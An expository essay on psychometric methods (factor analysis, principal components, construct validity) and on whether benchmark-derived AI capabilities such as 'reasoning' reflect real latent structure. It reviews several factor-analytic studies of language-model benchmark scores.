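# Whether AI capability constructs track real latent structure

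## Benchmarks, capabilities and factors

A language model is a computer system trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word. Large models now write software, solve mathematical problems and carry out long tasks. People describe them in the terms they use for human minds, saying that a model has "reasoning ability", broad "knowledge" or, in safety work, a "dangerous capability". The evidence for these claims is mostly test scores. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, but it is not clear what this pattern means. It may reflect an ability inside the models, be a convenient summary of many scores, or result from which tests happened to be compared.

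Psychologists have faced the same problem with human test scores for over a century, and most of the research on language models uses their statistical methods. The basic methods are simple enough to work through by hand.

### From scores to abilities

A benchmark is a standard test for models. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) divides a benchmark into a task and a metric, which together stand for a phenomenon that nobody can measure directly. In its example, GSM8K, the task is to answer grade-school math word problems, the metric is whether the answer exactly matches the correct one, and the phenomenon is "multi-step mathematical reasoning". A model's performance is its score, say 91%, and readers infer the model's reasoning ability from that score.

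A capability construct is a general ability, such as reasoning, that people attribute to a model because of its performance on particular tasks. This inference can fail if, for example, the test questions were in the training text, the answer key contains mistakes, or the model knows the answer but gets the required format wrong. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that people care whether a system can do mathematics, because they want it to file their taxes or teach their children, and that hardly anyone cares about a particular benchmark score for its own sake. One flawed test is weak evidence of such an ability, and several tests with different flaws are better evidence if there is some way to separate what they share from what is specific to each.

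The analysis starts with a score matrix, a table with one row per model and one column for each benchmark in the set, or battery. Benchmarks use different scales, such as percentages or ratings in the thousands, so analysts first standardise each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, to give it mean 0 and variance 1. The correlation between two benchmarks is then the average, over all the models, of the product of their standardised scores. It is 1 if the scores rise and fall together in exact proportion, 0 if they have no linear relation, and −1 if one falls in exact proportion as the other rises. When every pair of tests in a battery correlates positively, psychologists call this pattern a positive manifold. Charles Spearman found it in human mental tests in 1904.

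Correlations of this kind describe a set of models, not any single model. If every model in the table were equally good at arithmetic, arithmetic would produce no correlations, however good they were. The methods below therefore cannot detect an ability that all the models have to the same degree.

### The factor model

A latent variable is a quantity that researchers infer from the pattern of observed scores because they cannot observe it directly. Factor analysis posits a small number of latent variables, called factors, to explain why the scores correlate. With a single factor, a model's standardised score on benchmark *i* is

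*xᵢ = λᵢ f + eᵢ*

Here *f* is the model's level on the factor. The loading *λᵢ* is a fixed number for each benchmark that measures how strongly its scores depend on the factor. The error *eᵢ* is the rest of the score. With several factors, the equation becomes *x = Lf + e*, where *L* is a table of loadings with a row for each benchmark and a column for each factor.

The model also assumes that the errors are uncorrelated with the factors and with one another, so two benchmarks can correlate only through the factors. With one factor of variance 1, the correlation between benchmarks *i* and *j* must equal *λᵢλⱼ*, the product of their loadings. The variance of each benchmark splits into a common part *λᵢ²* (its communality) and a unique part 1 − *λᵢ²*. The unique part contains random noise and anything systematic that affects only that benchmark, such as an odd answer format. If two benchmarks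 share that format, its effect is no longer unique, and the analysis will put it into a factor.

If models have a specifically mathematical ability, two mathematics benchmarks should load on the same factor, and a geography quiz should load on it less. Psychologists call these two conditions convergent and discriminant validity. Kearns explains that both matter because, if a mathematics benchmark correlates no better with another mathematics benchmark than with geography trivia, the scores are no evidence of a mathematical ability as opposed to a general facility with benchmarks. This is true even if the models solve mathematical problems well.

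### Principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) answers a different question, though it looks similar and people often use it as if it were the same thing. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the benchmarks that varies most across the models. The squared weights must add up to 1, because otherwise one could get any variance by making the weights bigger. The second component is the weighted sum with the most variance among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on until there are as many components as benchmarks.

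The variance of each component is an eigenvalue of the correlation matrix, the table of correlations between all pairs of benchmarks. Each standardised benchmark has a variance of 1, so the eigenvalues add up to the number of benchmarks. Dividing a component's eigenvalue by that number gives the component's share of the total variance.

A principal component is a weighted combination of observed scores, and you can compute one for any table of scores. Even if three benchmarks were unrelated, the first component would account for at least a third of their variance. A factor is a hypothesis about what causes the correlations between scores, so it can fail to fit the data. Kearns describes PCA as the special case of a factor model in which all the errors are zero. PCA therefore has no separate term for variance specific to one benchmark, and that variance ends up in the components.

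For this reason, Preacher and MacCallum (2003), in *Repairing Tom Swift's Electric Factor Analysis Machine*, recommend PCA for reducing many variables to a few, and factor analysis for identifying constructs that explain correlations. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, and Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, both choose factor analysis for language models for similar reasons. This does not make PCA a worse method, since someone who only wants a compact score for forecasting may not care whether it contains some benchmark-specific variance, as long as the forecasts are good.

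### Three benchmarks

If three benchmarks, of word problems, logic puzzles and science questions, each correlate at 0.8 with the other two, the first component weights them equally. Its eigenvalue is 1 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.6, and the other two eigenvalues are each 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. The eigenvalues add up to 3, the number of benchmarks, so the first component accounts for 2.6/3, or 87%, of the variance. This is the simplest case of a formula that *An Empirical Kaiser Criterion* (Braeken and van Assen, 2017) gives for batteries of any size.

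In a single-factor model, the product of any two loadings has to be 0.8, so each loading is the square root of 0.8, about 0.89. These loadings reproduce all three correlations exactly. Each benchmark has 80% common variance and 20% unique variance.

The component and the factor are close but not identical. The three benchmarks have a common variance of 3 × 0.8 = 2.4, but the component has a variance of 2.6 because the weighted sum also includes 0.2 of unique variance. The component therefore correlates with each benchmark at 0.93, while the factor loading is 0.89. Preacher and MacCallum note that PCA typically exaggerates loadings in this way. The gap is small here because the correlations between benchmarks are high. If they were 0.3, the component would correlate with each benchmark at 0.73, which would seem strong, while the factor loading would be a moderate 0.55.

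The exact fit is nearly automatic. With three loadings to choose and three correlations to reproduce, one factor will fit any three positive correlations, as long as none is smaller than the product of the other two. A real test needs at least four benchmarks, which have six correlations, while a one-factor model has only four loadings to match them. The model then makes a testable prediction. If the four benchmarks are split into two pairs, the product of the correlations within the pairs must be the same for all three ways of splitting them.

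Even if a factor model passes this test, we still don't know what the factor is. *f* could be an ability to reason in steps, which all three benchmarks demand. It could be just the size of the AI model, with bigger models doing better at everything for many unrelated reasons. Or it could be the amount of exam-style text in the training data. Each explanation would produce the same three correlations of 0.8, first eigenvalue of 2.6 and loadings of 0.89, so no further calculation on the same table can distinguish them. Researchers name the factor by looking at which benchmarks load most highly on it and thinking of a word that covers them. Maimon and colleagues instead have language models propose a label from summaries of the relevant tasks, and note that the labels have no effect on the factors.

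### More than one factor

With two or more factors there is a further freedom. Take four benchmarks, in algebra, geometry, history and geography. Algebra and geometry correlate at 0.73, as do history and geography, and every mixed pair correlates at 0.48. At least three sets of loadings give exactly these correlations, apart from rounding:

| Description | Algebra, geometry | History, geography |
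|---|---|---|
| Two uncorrelated factors, each leaning towards one subject | 0.80 and 0.30 | 0.30 and 0.80 |
| A general factor and a contrast between the subjects | 0.78 and 0.35 | 0.78 and −0.35 |
| Two factors that correlate at 0.66, one for each subject | 0.85 and 0 | 0 and 0.85 |

The general factor and its contrast fit the same data exactly as well as the two correlated factors do. Someone who saw only the first solution would conclude that models have one broad ability, with a tilt towards mathematics or towards knowledge, while someone who saw only the second would conclude that they have two abilities that tend to go together.

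Moving between such descriptions is called rotation, because one can plot the loadings as points on a graph and turn the axes while the points stay fixed. There are infinitely many rotations. Researchers usually look for "simple structure", a practice that goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in which each factor has high loadings on its own group of tests and low loadings elsewhere. Orthogonal rotations keep the factors uncorrelated, while oblique rotations let them correlate. Preacher and MacCallum favour oblique rotations because there is seldom any reason to expect real causes to be independent, and if they are, an oblique method will give nearly the same answer as an orthogonal one. That seems right as statistical advice. But simple structure is a standard of readability, and showing that the most readable axes also correspond to something in the models takes further argument.

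Before rotating, the researcher has to decide how many factors to keep. Kaiser's rule is to keep one factor for each eigenvalue above 1, on the reasoning that a factor should account for more variance than a single benchmark does. The rule can miss factors. The four benchmarks above have eigenvalues of 2.69, 0.77, 0.27 and 0.27, so a researcher following the rule would keep one factor, even though one factor cannot reproduce the correlations.

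More often, people worry that Kaiser's rule finds too many factors. If benchmarks were uncorrelated, all the eigenvalues would equal 1 given unlimited models, but in a finite sample chance correlations push some above 1 and others below. Braeken and van Assen give the approximate range as (1 − √γ)² to (1 + √γ)², where γ is the number of variables divided by the number of cases. For random scores of 48 models on 12 benchmarks, γ is 0.25 and the eigenvalues run from about 0.25 to 2.25. Roughly half will exceed 1, so Kaiser's rule would report five or six factors in pure noise.

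Horn (1965), in *A rationale and test for the number of factors in factor analysis*, proposed the remedy that later authors named parallel analysis. The analyst generates many tables of random numbers, each the same size as the real table, and computes their eigenvalues. The analyst then compares each eigenvalue from the real table with the random eigenvalues of the same rank, starting with the largest. In the common modern version, a factor is kept only if its eigenvalue exceeds 95% of its random counterparts, and counting stops at the first factor that fails. The choice of rule can change the result a good deal. In a retrospective for *Psychometrika*, the psychologist John McArdle recalls that Horn tried both rules on one set of 65 ability tests, and that Kaiser's rule gave 16 factors while parallel analysis gave 9.

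Parallel analysis is the better rule, but Braeken and van Assen report that it finds too few factors when the factors correlate strongly and each has only a few tests. This weakness is a problem for work on language models. In the four-benchmark example, the second eigenvalue is 0.77, below the value close to 1 that random data would give, so parallel analysis also keeps one factor. A one-factor result may therefore mean that there is one factor, or that there are several related factors with too few benchmarks each to separate them.

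A high share of explained variance doesn't show that factors match real latent structure either. In 1967 J. Scott Armstrong published a parable about an analyst, Tom Swift, who measures 63 metal boxes in 11 ways, all of which depend on five quantities: thickness, width, length, density and cost per pound. Swift runs a PCA, applies Kaiser's rule, rotates, and gets three components that account for 90.7% of the variance. He names them compactness, intensity and shortness. "Intensity" merges density and cost per pound, which he regards as separate. Armstrong took this as a warning against deriving theories from factor analysis at all. Preacher and MacCallum reply that Swift made nearly every avoidable mistake, starting with the use of PCA, and that some of his data broke the model's assumptions anyway, since volume is a product of lengths and not a weighted sum. Their argument about method is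 stronger, but Armstrong still has a point about the analyst's position, because Swift couldn't have known from the 90.7% that anything was wrong.

### Three answers

If a careful analysis of benchmark scores yields a factor that researchers call "reasoning", that factor could be one of three things, each of which supports different conclusions. Which of the three applies may also vary by construct.

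"Reasoning" could refer to real structure, something in the models that produces the scores on all these benchmarks. The word would then mark a division that exists whether or not anybody tests for it, which philosophers call a natural kind. This interpretation supports the most inferences. One could predict scores on new tasks, even ones quite unlike the old ones, as long as they draw on the same ability. One could explain a model's success by its reasoning ability without circularity. One could also predict the results of interventions. If a developer improved the ability itself, rather than just drilling the model on logic puzzles, scores on word problems and science questions should rise too.

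The factor could also be a useful summary of scores that move together, with one number capturing most of the movement, even if no single thing in the models causes it. Maimon and colleagues take roughly this view of their own factors, which they call "skills" while explaining that the word only describes a dimension of model behaviour. A summary can still support forecasts. If models with high scores on these benchmarks have generally been good at debugging, the next high-scoring model probably will be too, provided it was built in much the same way. A new training method could break the pattern without warning. A summary also gives no reason to expect that training on logic puzzles will help with science questions.

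In the worst case, the grouping is arbitrary. The factor would then result from the particular benchmarks in the battery or the particular models in the table, and another reasonable selection would have produced different factors with equally plausible names. A high score on "reasoning" would mean only that a model did well on those tests, and it would support no conclusion about any other task. This would be a serious loss for safety evaluators, because the tasks that matter most often can't be tested responsibly, and evaluators have to infer performance on them from results on other tasks.

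## What it would mean for a capability to be a real latent variable

Someone who says that a model "has reasoning ability" could be making any of three claims. The weakest is that the model succeeds on certain tasks. A stronger claim is that it would succeed with suitable prompting, even if it hasn't so far. The strongest is that some property inside the model causes its successes. People easily shift from one claim to another, though benchmark scores support them to very different degrees.

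### Success, disposition and cause

The claim that a model succeeds at a kind of task is close to a summary of the data. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026), for instance, defines a capability as a model's stable pattern of performance over groups of test items that share similar conditions. A single wrong answer doesn't show that the capability is missing, because ambiguous wording or a scoring error could have caused it. But since this definition equates the capability with the pattern, the capability can't explain why the pattern occurs.

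A disposition is a property that shows itself only in the right circumstances. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Philosophers have long tried to analyse human abilities similarly, saying that a person who can swim is one who would swim if she tried. It is doubtful that language models try to do anything, so philosophers who have adapted the analysis to machine learning replace trying with an explanation of the model's output. On their account, a model can do a task if there are some background conditions, such as a style of prompt and a method of sampling answers, under which its output is reliably correct whenever the best explanation of that output is that it was directed at the task.

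The clause about explanation rules out correct answers that don't come from the capability being tested. If a prompt tells a model to answer 43 to everything and then asks for 18 + 25, the model will get the sum right without adding. A tester can expose this by changing the input. If the model is adding, replacing 18 with 19 should change its answer, but replacing "+" with "plus" should not. A model following the instruction will still answer 43 after the first change. A model that has memorised answers will fail in much the same way when the numbers are new.

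The account also separates what a model can do from what it usually attempts. Training a model to refuse requests for hate speech mostly makes it attempt hate speech less often. A clever prompt can often get around the refusal, so a refusal is weak evidence that a model lacks a capability.

A harder case is a model that does well in only one prompt format. Suppose it solves 90% of a set of logic puzzles as multiple-choice questions, but only 30% of the same puzzles when it has to write out the answer. On the dispositional account, one favourable set of conditions is enough, so the model seems to have the ability as long as it is really solving the puzzles. To check this, a tester could shuffle the options, rename the characters, or alter a premise so that a different option becomes correct. If the model has just been picking the longest option, its answers will not change to match the altered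 premise.

Even when a model passes these checks, it can be unclear how to treat the format of the question. Turning a multiple-choice question into an open one doesn't change the puzzle, so it looks like an irrelevant change that shouldn't affect whether the model solves it. But the format is also a background condition, which the tester may set to suit the model. The best solution is to consider only the inputs that the model will receive in use. The model can solve these puzzles for a service that sends it only multiple-choice questions, but it can't reliably solve them for people who type questions in their own words. Saying that it "can reason" without naming a setting hides this difference.

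All these checks test behaviour, so two models could pass every one of them, one by working through the premises and the other by using shortcuts that happen to work on every puzzle tried so far. The two models differ on the causal claim, and to support it researchers need evidence about how the models produce their answers.

### Three accounts of construct validity

A benchmark has construct validity to the degree that it measures the construct its designers say it measures. Psychologists disagree about what this requires, including whether the construct has to exist.

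Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, begin with traits that have no perfect measure. They imagine a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough for predicting sweating, but the claim that the test measures proneness to anxiety needs more support. In the example, scores also correlate at 0.45 with ratings of tenseness by the students' fraternity brothers, at 0.55 with how much painful electric shocks impair thinking, and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. They hardly correlate with social class or career aims, which makes it unlikely that the test measures academic ambition.

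On this view, a construct gets its meaning from a web of expected relations to observations and to other constructs. Cronbach and Meehl called this web a nomological network, which Trochim, in *The Nomological Network*, translates as "lawful network". A test is valid if its scores fit the network. If two tests don't correlate as expected, either test or the idea of the construct could be at fault, and Cronbach and Meehl admit that the correlation alone can't show which. Building networks also takes a lot of work. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, complains that few psychologists do it, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are.

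Samuel Messick and later Michael Kane treated validity as a matter of the argument built on test scores. Freiesleben (2026) explains in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* that, on their view, the evidence and background assumptions have to justify a particular interpretation and use of the scores, and the ethical consequences of that use also matter. A logic benchmark could be good enough for choosing a puzzle-solving assistant but inadequate for choosing one that checks contracts. This account does not address what exists inside the model.

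The third account makes such a claim central. *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) argues that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. On this view, correlations may be evidence of validity but do not constitute it.

The accounts can lead to different conclusions about the same benchmark. Larger models might do better on logic puzzles and on every related test, in exactly the pattern a theory of reasoning predicts, but only because they have memorised more puzzles of every kind. The scores would fit the network, at least until someone adds a test on which memorising doesn't help. For Messick and Kane, the scores could justify choosing a model for familiar puzzles but not for new ones. For Borsboom and colleagues, the benchmark wouldn't measure reasoning, because differences in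 reasoning caused none of the differences in scores.

### Causes and composites

In a reflective model, the latent variable causes the scores. *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) gives the example of a personality questionnaire on which dominant people are more likely to agree that they would make good military leaders. Their dominance comes before the answer. In a formative model, the scores make up the variable. Socioeconomic status, for instance, combines income, education and neighbourhood. A pay rise improves someone's status, but the higher status doesn't cause the pay rise. Such a composite can help predict people's health without existing apart from its components.

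The two models require different evidence. If one ability causes success on several benchmarks, their scores should correlate, and dropping a benchmark should make the measurement less precise without changing what is measured. The parts of a composite need not correlate, and dropping one changes what the composite is. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, mention the Apgar score, a composite of five separate signs of a newborn's condition. If scores on two reasoning benchmarks don't correlate, that is evidence against a single reasoning ability behind both, but not against a "reasoning index" that averages them.

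Research on language models uses both kinds. A leaderboard average is formative. The factor model is reflective, and so is the model that *Quantifying construct validity* (Kearns, 2026) proposes, in which capabilities produce the observed results, apart from measurement error. It is a mistake to cite an average as the cause of the scores it was computed from.

Good statistical fit doesn't make a composite a cause. Borsboom and colleagues describe a demonstration in which a researcher treated people's coin tosses as answers to test questions. The results still perfectly fitted the Rasch model, a standard model in which a single ability sets each person's chance of getting each item right. Fit doesn't even settle whether a variable is continuous or categorical, since correlations that fit five continuous personality factors fit six distinct personality types equally well.

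Borsboom and colleagues nonetheless argue that reflective models make sense only if the analyst takes the latent variable to be real. Their main reason is that the analyst's estimates can be wrong. An estimate that one model reasons better than another can be mistaken only if there is a true ordering of the two. A weighted sum of scores can't be wrong in this way. If the factor were just the sum, each battery would also define its own variable, and two batteries could never measure the same ability. The argument is persuasive about what a factor model asserts, but the assertion may still be false. An analyst who only wants a summary can avoid the argument by not claiming to estimate anything.

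### Differences between models

Even a real factor need not exist inside any one model. Borsboom and colleagues make this point about people. A factor analysis of IQ scores compares people with one another, so it can support the claim that Einstein outscores John because he is more intelligent than John. It does not show how Einstein arrives at an answer, so it cannot support the claim that he could not have come up with E = mc² without his extraordinary intelligence, which treats intelligence as a force at work in him. Borsboom and colleagues imagine Einstein continuing the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 in steps, none of which is "intelligence": he sees the numbers, holds them in working memory, tries out some rules, notices that each number is the sum of the previous two, and writes 13.

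With height, the two kinds of claim coincide. Platform shoes would let Einstein reach the same shelf as a taller man. Whether a mental ability works like height is an empirical question that comparisons between people can't answer. Borsboom and colleagues cite simulations by Peter Molenaar and others in which some simulated people had one factor, some had two, and so on. When the researchers compared these people at a single moment, a model with one or two factors fitted the data very well, even if most of the people had some other structure.

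Borsboom and colleagues call a construct locally homogeneous if the same dimension describes both differences between people and changes within each person, as may be true of mood or arousal. It is locally heterogeneous if different people have different structures. A very stable trait could be locally irrelevant, explaining differences between people but no changes within any of them. Borsboom and colleagues suggest such a trait can still be real, as a property of the population.

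Two language models could have the same level on a "reasoning" factor in a table of 50 models even if one solves word problems by writing out equations and the other by matching each problem to similar ones in its training text. Nobody can therefore infer from the factor alone that a particular model solved a particular problem because of its reasoning ability.

Researchers who study models can do more about this gap than psychologists can. Psychologists can't test whether one person has a fixed probability of answering an item correctly, because people remember questions, so test theorists imagine brainwashing the person between attempts. A language model with fixed parameters can answer the same question a thousand times with no memory of earlier attempts. Developers can also save copies of a model during training and check whether its scores rise along the dimension that separates it from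 other models. If they do, that would be some evidence that the factor is locally homogeneous, though training changes many things at once.

### Freiesleben's case for networks

Freiesleben argues that the network account suits language models best, at least for now. He starts from the way people understand the words. If they hear that a model can reason, they expect what they would expect of a human reasoner, including related abilities such as a good memory. A "reasoning" benchmark therefore has to justify more than a claim about its own questions. From there, the argument runs roughly as follows:

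1. On the causal account, a benchmark measures reasoning only if reasoning exists in the model and causes its scores.
2. Nobody has shown this. Interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of models, have found mechanisms for narrow things such as addition or facts about Paris, but no robust counterpart to a complex capability such as reasoning.
3. It would be too strict to give up talk of capabilities altogether, because such talk helps people to describe and predict what models do.
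4. A realist could weaken the causal account by identifying a capability with the behaviour itself. But success on one kind of task doesn't cause success on another, so this leaves only a pattern of relations, much as in the network account.
5. Messick and Kane's account avoids claims about existence, but it offers little help in saying what reasoning is. Kane himself accepts that theoretical constructs typically need a network.
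6. A network gives "reasoning" a definite meaning without requiring that it exist as a thing inside the model. It is also easier to build for models than for people, since researchers can give the same model as many further tests as they like.

Freiesleben proposes starting from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which has three layers: narrow tasks, broad capabilities such as reasoning, and a general factor. Researchers would design a benchmark for each task and define the reasoning score as a weighted average of the relevant ones. They would then check, for example, that reasoning correlates with working memory and is roughly independent of emotional intelligence. If the data conflict with the theory, Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first. He allows that models may eventually need their own theory, but a theory revised to fit models would no longer guarantee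 that "reasoning" means what people expect it to mean.

A causal realist's best reply begins with the second premise. If nobody knows whether reasoning exists in models, nobody knows whether the benchmarks measure it, and a more lenient definition of validity doesn't change that. This matters in practice because a developer can't tell from correlations among past models whether a new training method improves reasoning or only puzzle scores.

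Cronbach and Meehl's favourite example helps the realist. People first judged temperature by touch, then found that a column of mercury gave more regular results and stopped using touch as the standard. Eventually kinetic theory explained the expansion of mercury by events too small to see, which added a cause to the nomological network. In a related proposal, *Repositioning Construct Validity Theory* argues that psychology should move from nomological networks to judging theories by how well they explain.

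A realist can also make a weaker claim than Freiesleben supposes. Freiesleben looks for reasoning among the components of a single model, but the causal claim that Borsboom and colleagues defended in 2003 concerns differences between individuals. A realist could hold that models differ in reasoning and that these differences cause differences in scores, whatever goes on inside each model. Borsboom and colleagues concede that most latent variables can't be identified apart from their indicators, so explaining scores by differences in reasoning risks being circular. Developers could reduce that risk by training otherwise similar models in ways meant to change their reasoning and checking which scores change. This weaker realism still wouldn't explain why a particular model gave a particular answer.

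Freiesleben answers the objection that correlations are not enough by arguing that any real causal structure would produce systematic correlations, so fitting the network is at least a necessary condition. If there is no such structure, the fit still partly justifies using psychological words. A realist can accept that fit is necessary but deny that it is sufficient. The network account seems adequate for describing and comparing existing models, but it is too weak to predict what will happen when developers change how they make models.

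### Current benchmarks

Desai and colleagues performed a check close to the one Freiesleben recommends. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was meant to measure. After setting aside eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or had formatting problems, they compared how the rest ranked the models. Rankings on reasoning benchmarks often agreed with rankings on knowledge benchmarks as closely as with rankings on other reasoning benchmarks.

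Predicting individual answers gave a similar result. For each pair of benchmarks, the researchers predicted whether held-out answers were correct, using either one shared ability or a separate ability for each benchmark. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that the predictions rank a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Using separate abilities raised AUC by only 0.011 on average when one benchmark tested reasoning and the other knowledge, and by 0.016 when both tested reasoning. The gain was 0.062 when one benchmark tested whether models refuse harmful requests and the other whether they wrongly refuse harmless ones. The method can therefore find differences, at least when models that score high on one benchmark tend to score low on the other.

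Desai and colleagues also distinguished three answer formats, which were multiple choice, exact matching and grading by another language model. A shared format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept did, with coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138. Benchmark results may therefore partly reflect format dependence like that of the puzzle-solving model described above.

These results count against treating the current reasoning and knowledge scores as measures of two distinct abilities. They don't show whether the problem lies in the benchmarks or the concepts, which is the ambiguity Cronbach and Meehl described. A human-style network would also predict some correlation between reasoning and knowledge, and Desai and colleagues note that they did not remove the effect of a general dimension of ability.

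Many benchmark designers give users little help in resolving this ambiguity. Bean and colleagues searched 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading machine learning and language processing conferences, and found 2,189 that mentioned benchmarks and language models in their titles or abstracts. A language model narrowed these to 522. Then 29 experts reviewed those and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

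Of these articles, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of the definitions were contested, so only about 41% of all the articles gave a widely agreed definition. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3% took all their items from easily obtained datasets. Just 16.0% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. About half (53.4%) offered some evidence of construct validity, and 35.2% compared the benchmark with others for similar phenomena, which is the minimum needed to check it against a network.

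The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without going through these conferences, and usually only one expert coded each article in full. When two experts coded the same 46 articles, their agreement was moderate, at 0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Even so, coding errors alone are unlikely to explain the larger gaps.

Bean and colleagues also found that 61.2% of the articles treated their phenomenon as a composite of several abilities and 36.5% as a single whole. They recommend measuring the parts of a composite separately. For GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, they suggest rating how much reading comprehension and how much logical reasoning each problem demands, so that a wrong answer could help evaluators tell which of the two a model lacks.

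## One general factor or several abilities

Researchers who ran factor analyses on several tables of benchmark scores have reported anything from one factor to eight. These results conflict less than they seem to, because each team used different models, benchmarks and rules for deciding when to stop adding factors. It is more useful to look for findings that hold across these differences than to decide which team's count is correct.

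### Two early analyses

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) carried out what Kearns describes as the first factor analysis of language models. They used 29 models, mostly GPT-3 and its contemporaries, and 27 tasks from HELM, a large public test suite. They chose three factors using the Hull method, which balances how well a solution fits against how complicated it is, and allowed the factors to correlate. Reading and summarising tasks loaded mainly on the first factor, which they called comprehension (33% of the variance). Predicting the next word in various kinds of text loaded mainly on the second, language modelling (31%), and tasks involving mathematics and abstract patterns loaded mainly on the third, reasoning (17%).

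Some of the loadings were unexpected. TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, and BBQ, a test of social bias, had the highest loadings on the reasoning factor, slightly above grade-school mathematics. Two tasks that the first author had classified as deductive reasoning loaded at only 0.40 and 0.28. Burnell and colleagues suggest that models have to work out answers to the bias and truthfulness questions on the spot because stored knowledge would mislead them. Alternatively, the factor may partly reflect training to follow instructions, which correlated at 0.44 with this factor and at −0.50 with the language modelling factor.

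The three factors also fitted the data poorly. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how much better a model reproduces the correlations than one in which all the tests are unrelated. A perfect fit is 1, and the conventional minimum is 0.95. The three-factor model scored 0.70, which is unsurprising when 351 correlations are estimated from only 29 AI models. A Bayesian analysis, which works better with small samples, produced three similar factors.

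Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, started with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a site where people share models, and removed near-copies until 591 were left. They expected their 12 tests to show four abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, with a general factor above them. That model failed because it produced negative variances, which are impossible. Parallel analysis then supported a single factor, but a one-factor model also fitted badly. They settled on a general factor plus a smaller one for knowledge and reading, and let three pairs of tests share extra variance. The CFI, a measure of model fit, rose to 0.984, but this is less impressive than it looks because they had adjusted the model after seeing where it failed.

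The general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance, compared with 40–50% in typical human studies. Ilić and Gignac call it "artificial general ability" and leave open whether it reflects general intelligence. Intelligence tests are supposed to pose new problems, but models train on so much text that high scores could reflect achievement, meaning expertise they have already acquired.

Their battery was also narrow. Eleven of the 12 tests were multiple choice, and nine of those came from MMLU, an exam covering dozens of subjects. The three knowledge tests correlated with one another at 0.98 or 0.99. Ilić and Gignac accept that such similar tests may have inflated the general factor. The effect of answer format that Desai and colleagues found is another reason to suspect this.

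### From eight factors to one

Maimon and colleagues tested 60 models on a much broader battery of 44 tasks, including film-review sentiment, medical questions, summarisation and legal reasoning. They used principal axis factoring, a form of factor analysis, and kept the factors uncorrelated. They retained eight factors, based on Kaiser's rule and a requirement that the factors explain 85% of the variance: general language understanding, entailment and bias, long-document comprehension, instruction following, specialist knowledge, social and ethical judgement, precision, and graduate-level reasoning.

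They then tested how robust this eight-factor solution was. With six or seven factors, some of the eight merged or disappeared, while with nine or ten, the extra factors were redundant. Removing a random 30% of the models rotated the factors by less than 14 degrees, and removing any single task rotated them by at most 2.4 degrees, so the solution doesn't depend on a few unusual models or one unusual task. But every check used data from the same table, so the checks don't show that a different set of 44 tasks would give the same eight factors.

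Some of the eight factors are also much easier to interpret than others. Document comprehension has eight tasks with loadings of 0.79 or more, while the highest loading on social and ethical judgement is 0.38, for a task about toxic comments. General language understanding groups a paraphrase test based on news with a test on legal contracts. Maimon and colleagues attribute this grouping to both tests being relatively easy, so the factor may reflect difficulty more than a skill.

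Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, got the opposite result with the same factoring method. They analyzed scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis for 156 models on ten benchmarks. Using parallel analysis, they kept one factor, which explained 75% of the variance. All ten benchmarks loaded highly on it, from 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, to 0.94 for GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test.

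Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* compares how 15 benchmarks rank the same models, without using factor analysis. The median correlation between pairs of benchmarks is 0.73. It is 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A benchmark's ranking therefore predicts rankings within its own category only slightly better than rankings in other categories.

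These numbers warrant caution because a pair of benchmarks needed only five models in common to be included. Epoch AI also warns that benchmarks covering many years will correlate strongly, because a model from 2019 does worse than one from 2025 on almost anything. Benchmarks that cover only recent models can correlate less strongly.

| Study | Models | Tests | Rule for the number of factors | Result |
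|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Hull method | Three correlated factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Parallel analysis, then comparison of fit | A general factor and one smaller factor |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Kaiser's rule and 85% of variance | Eight uncorrelated factors |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Parallel analysis | One factor |

### Why both counts are defensible

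Kaiser's rule keeps factors with an eigenvalue above 1, so the share of variance a factor must explain depends on the number of tasks in the battery. The threshold is 2.3% for 44 tasks, 10% for ten and 20% for five. A small group of related tasks can therefore produce a factor that the rule keeps in a large battery but would drop in a smaller one, even if its share of the variance were the same. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) applied the rule to 19 models on five benchmarks and kept a single component, which explained 90% of the variance.

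However, the rule alone doesn't explain the difference between eight and one. The loadings that Haznitrama and colleagues report imply a first eigenvalue of about 7.7 out of 10. The other nine share the remaining 2.3, and a second factor would need nearly half of that to pass Kaiser's rule, so the rule would probably have given one factor here too. But requiring the factors to explain 85% of the variance would have added at least one more, since one factor explains only 75%.

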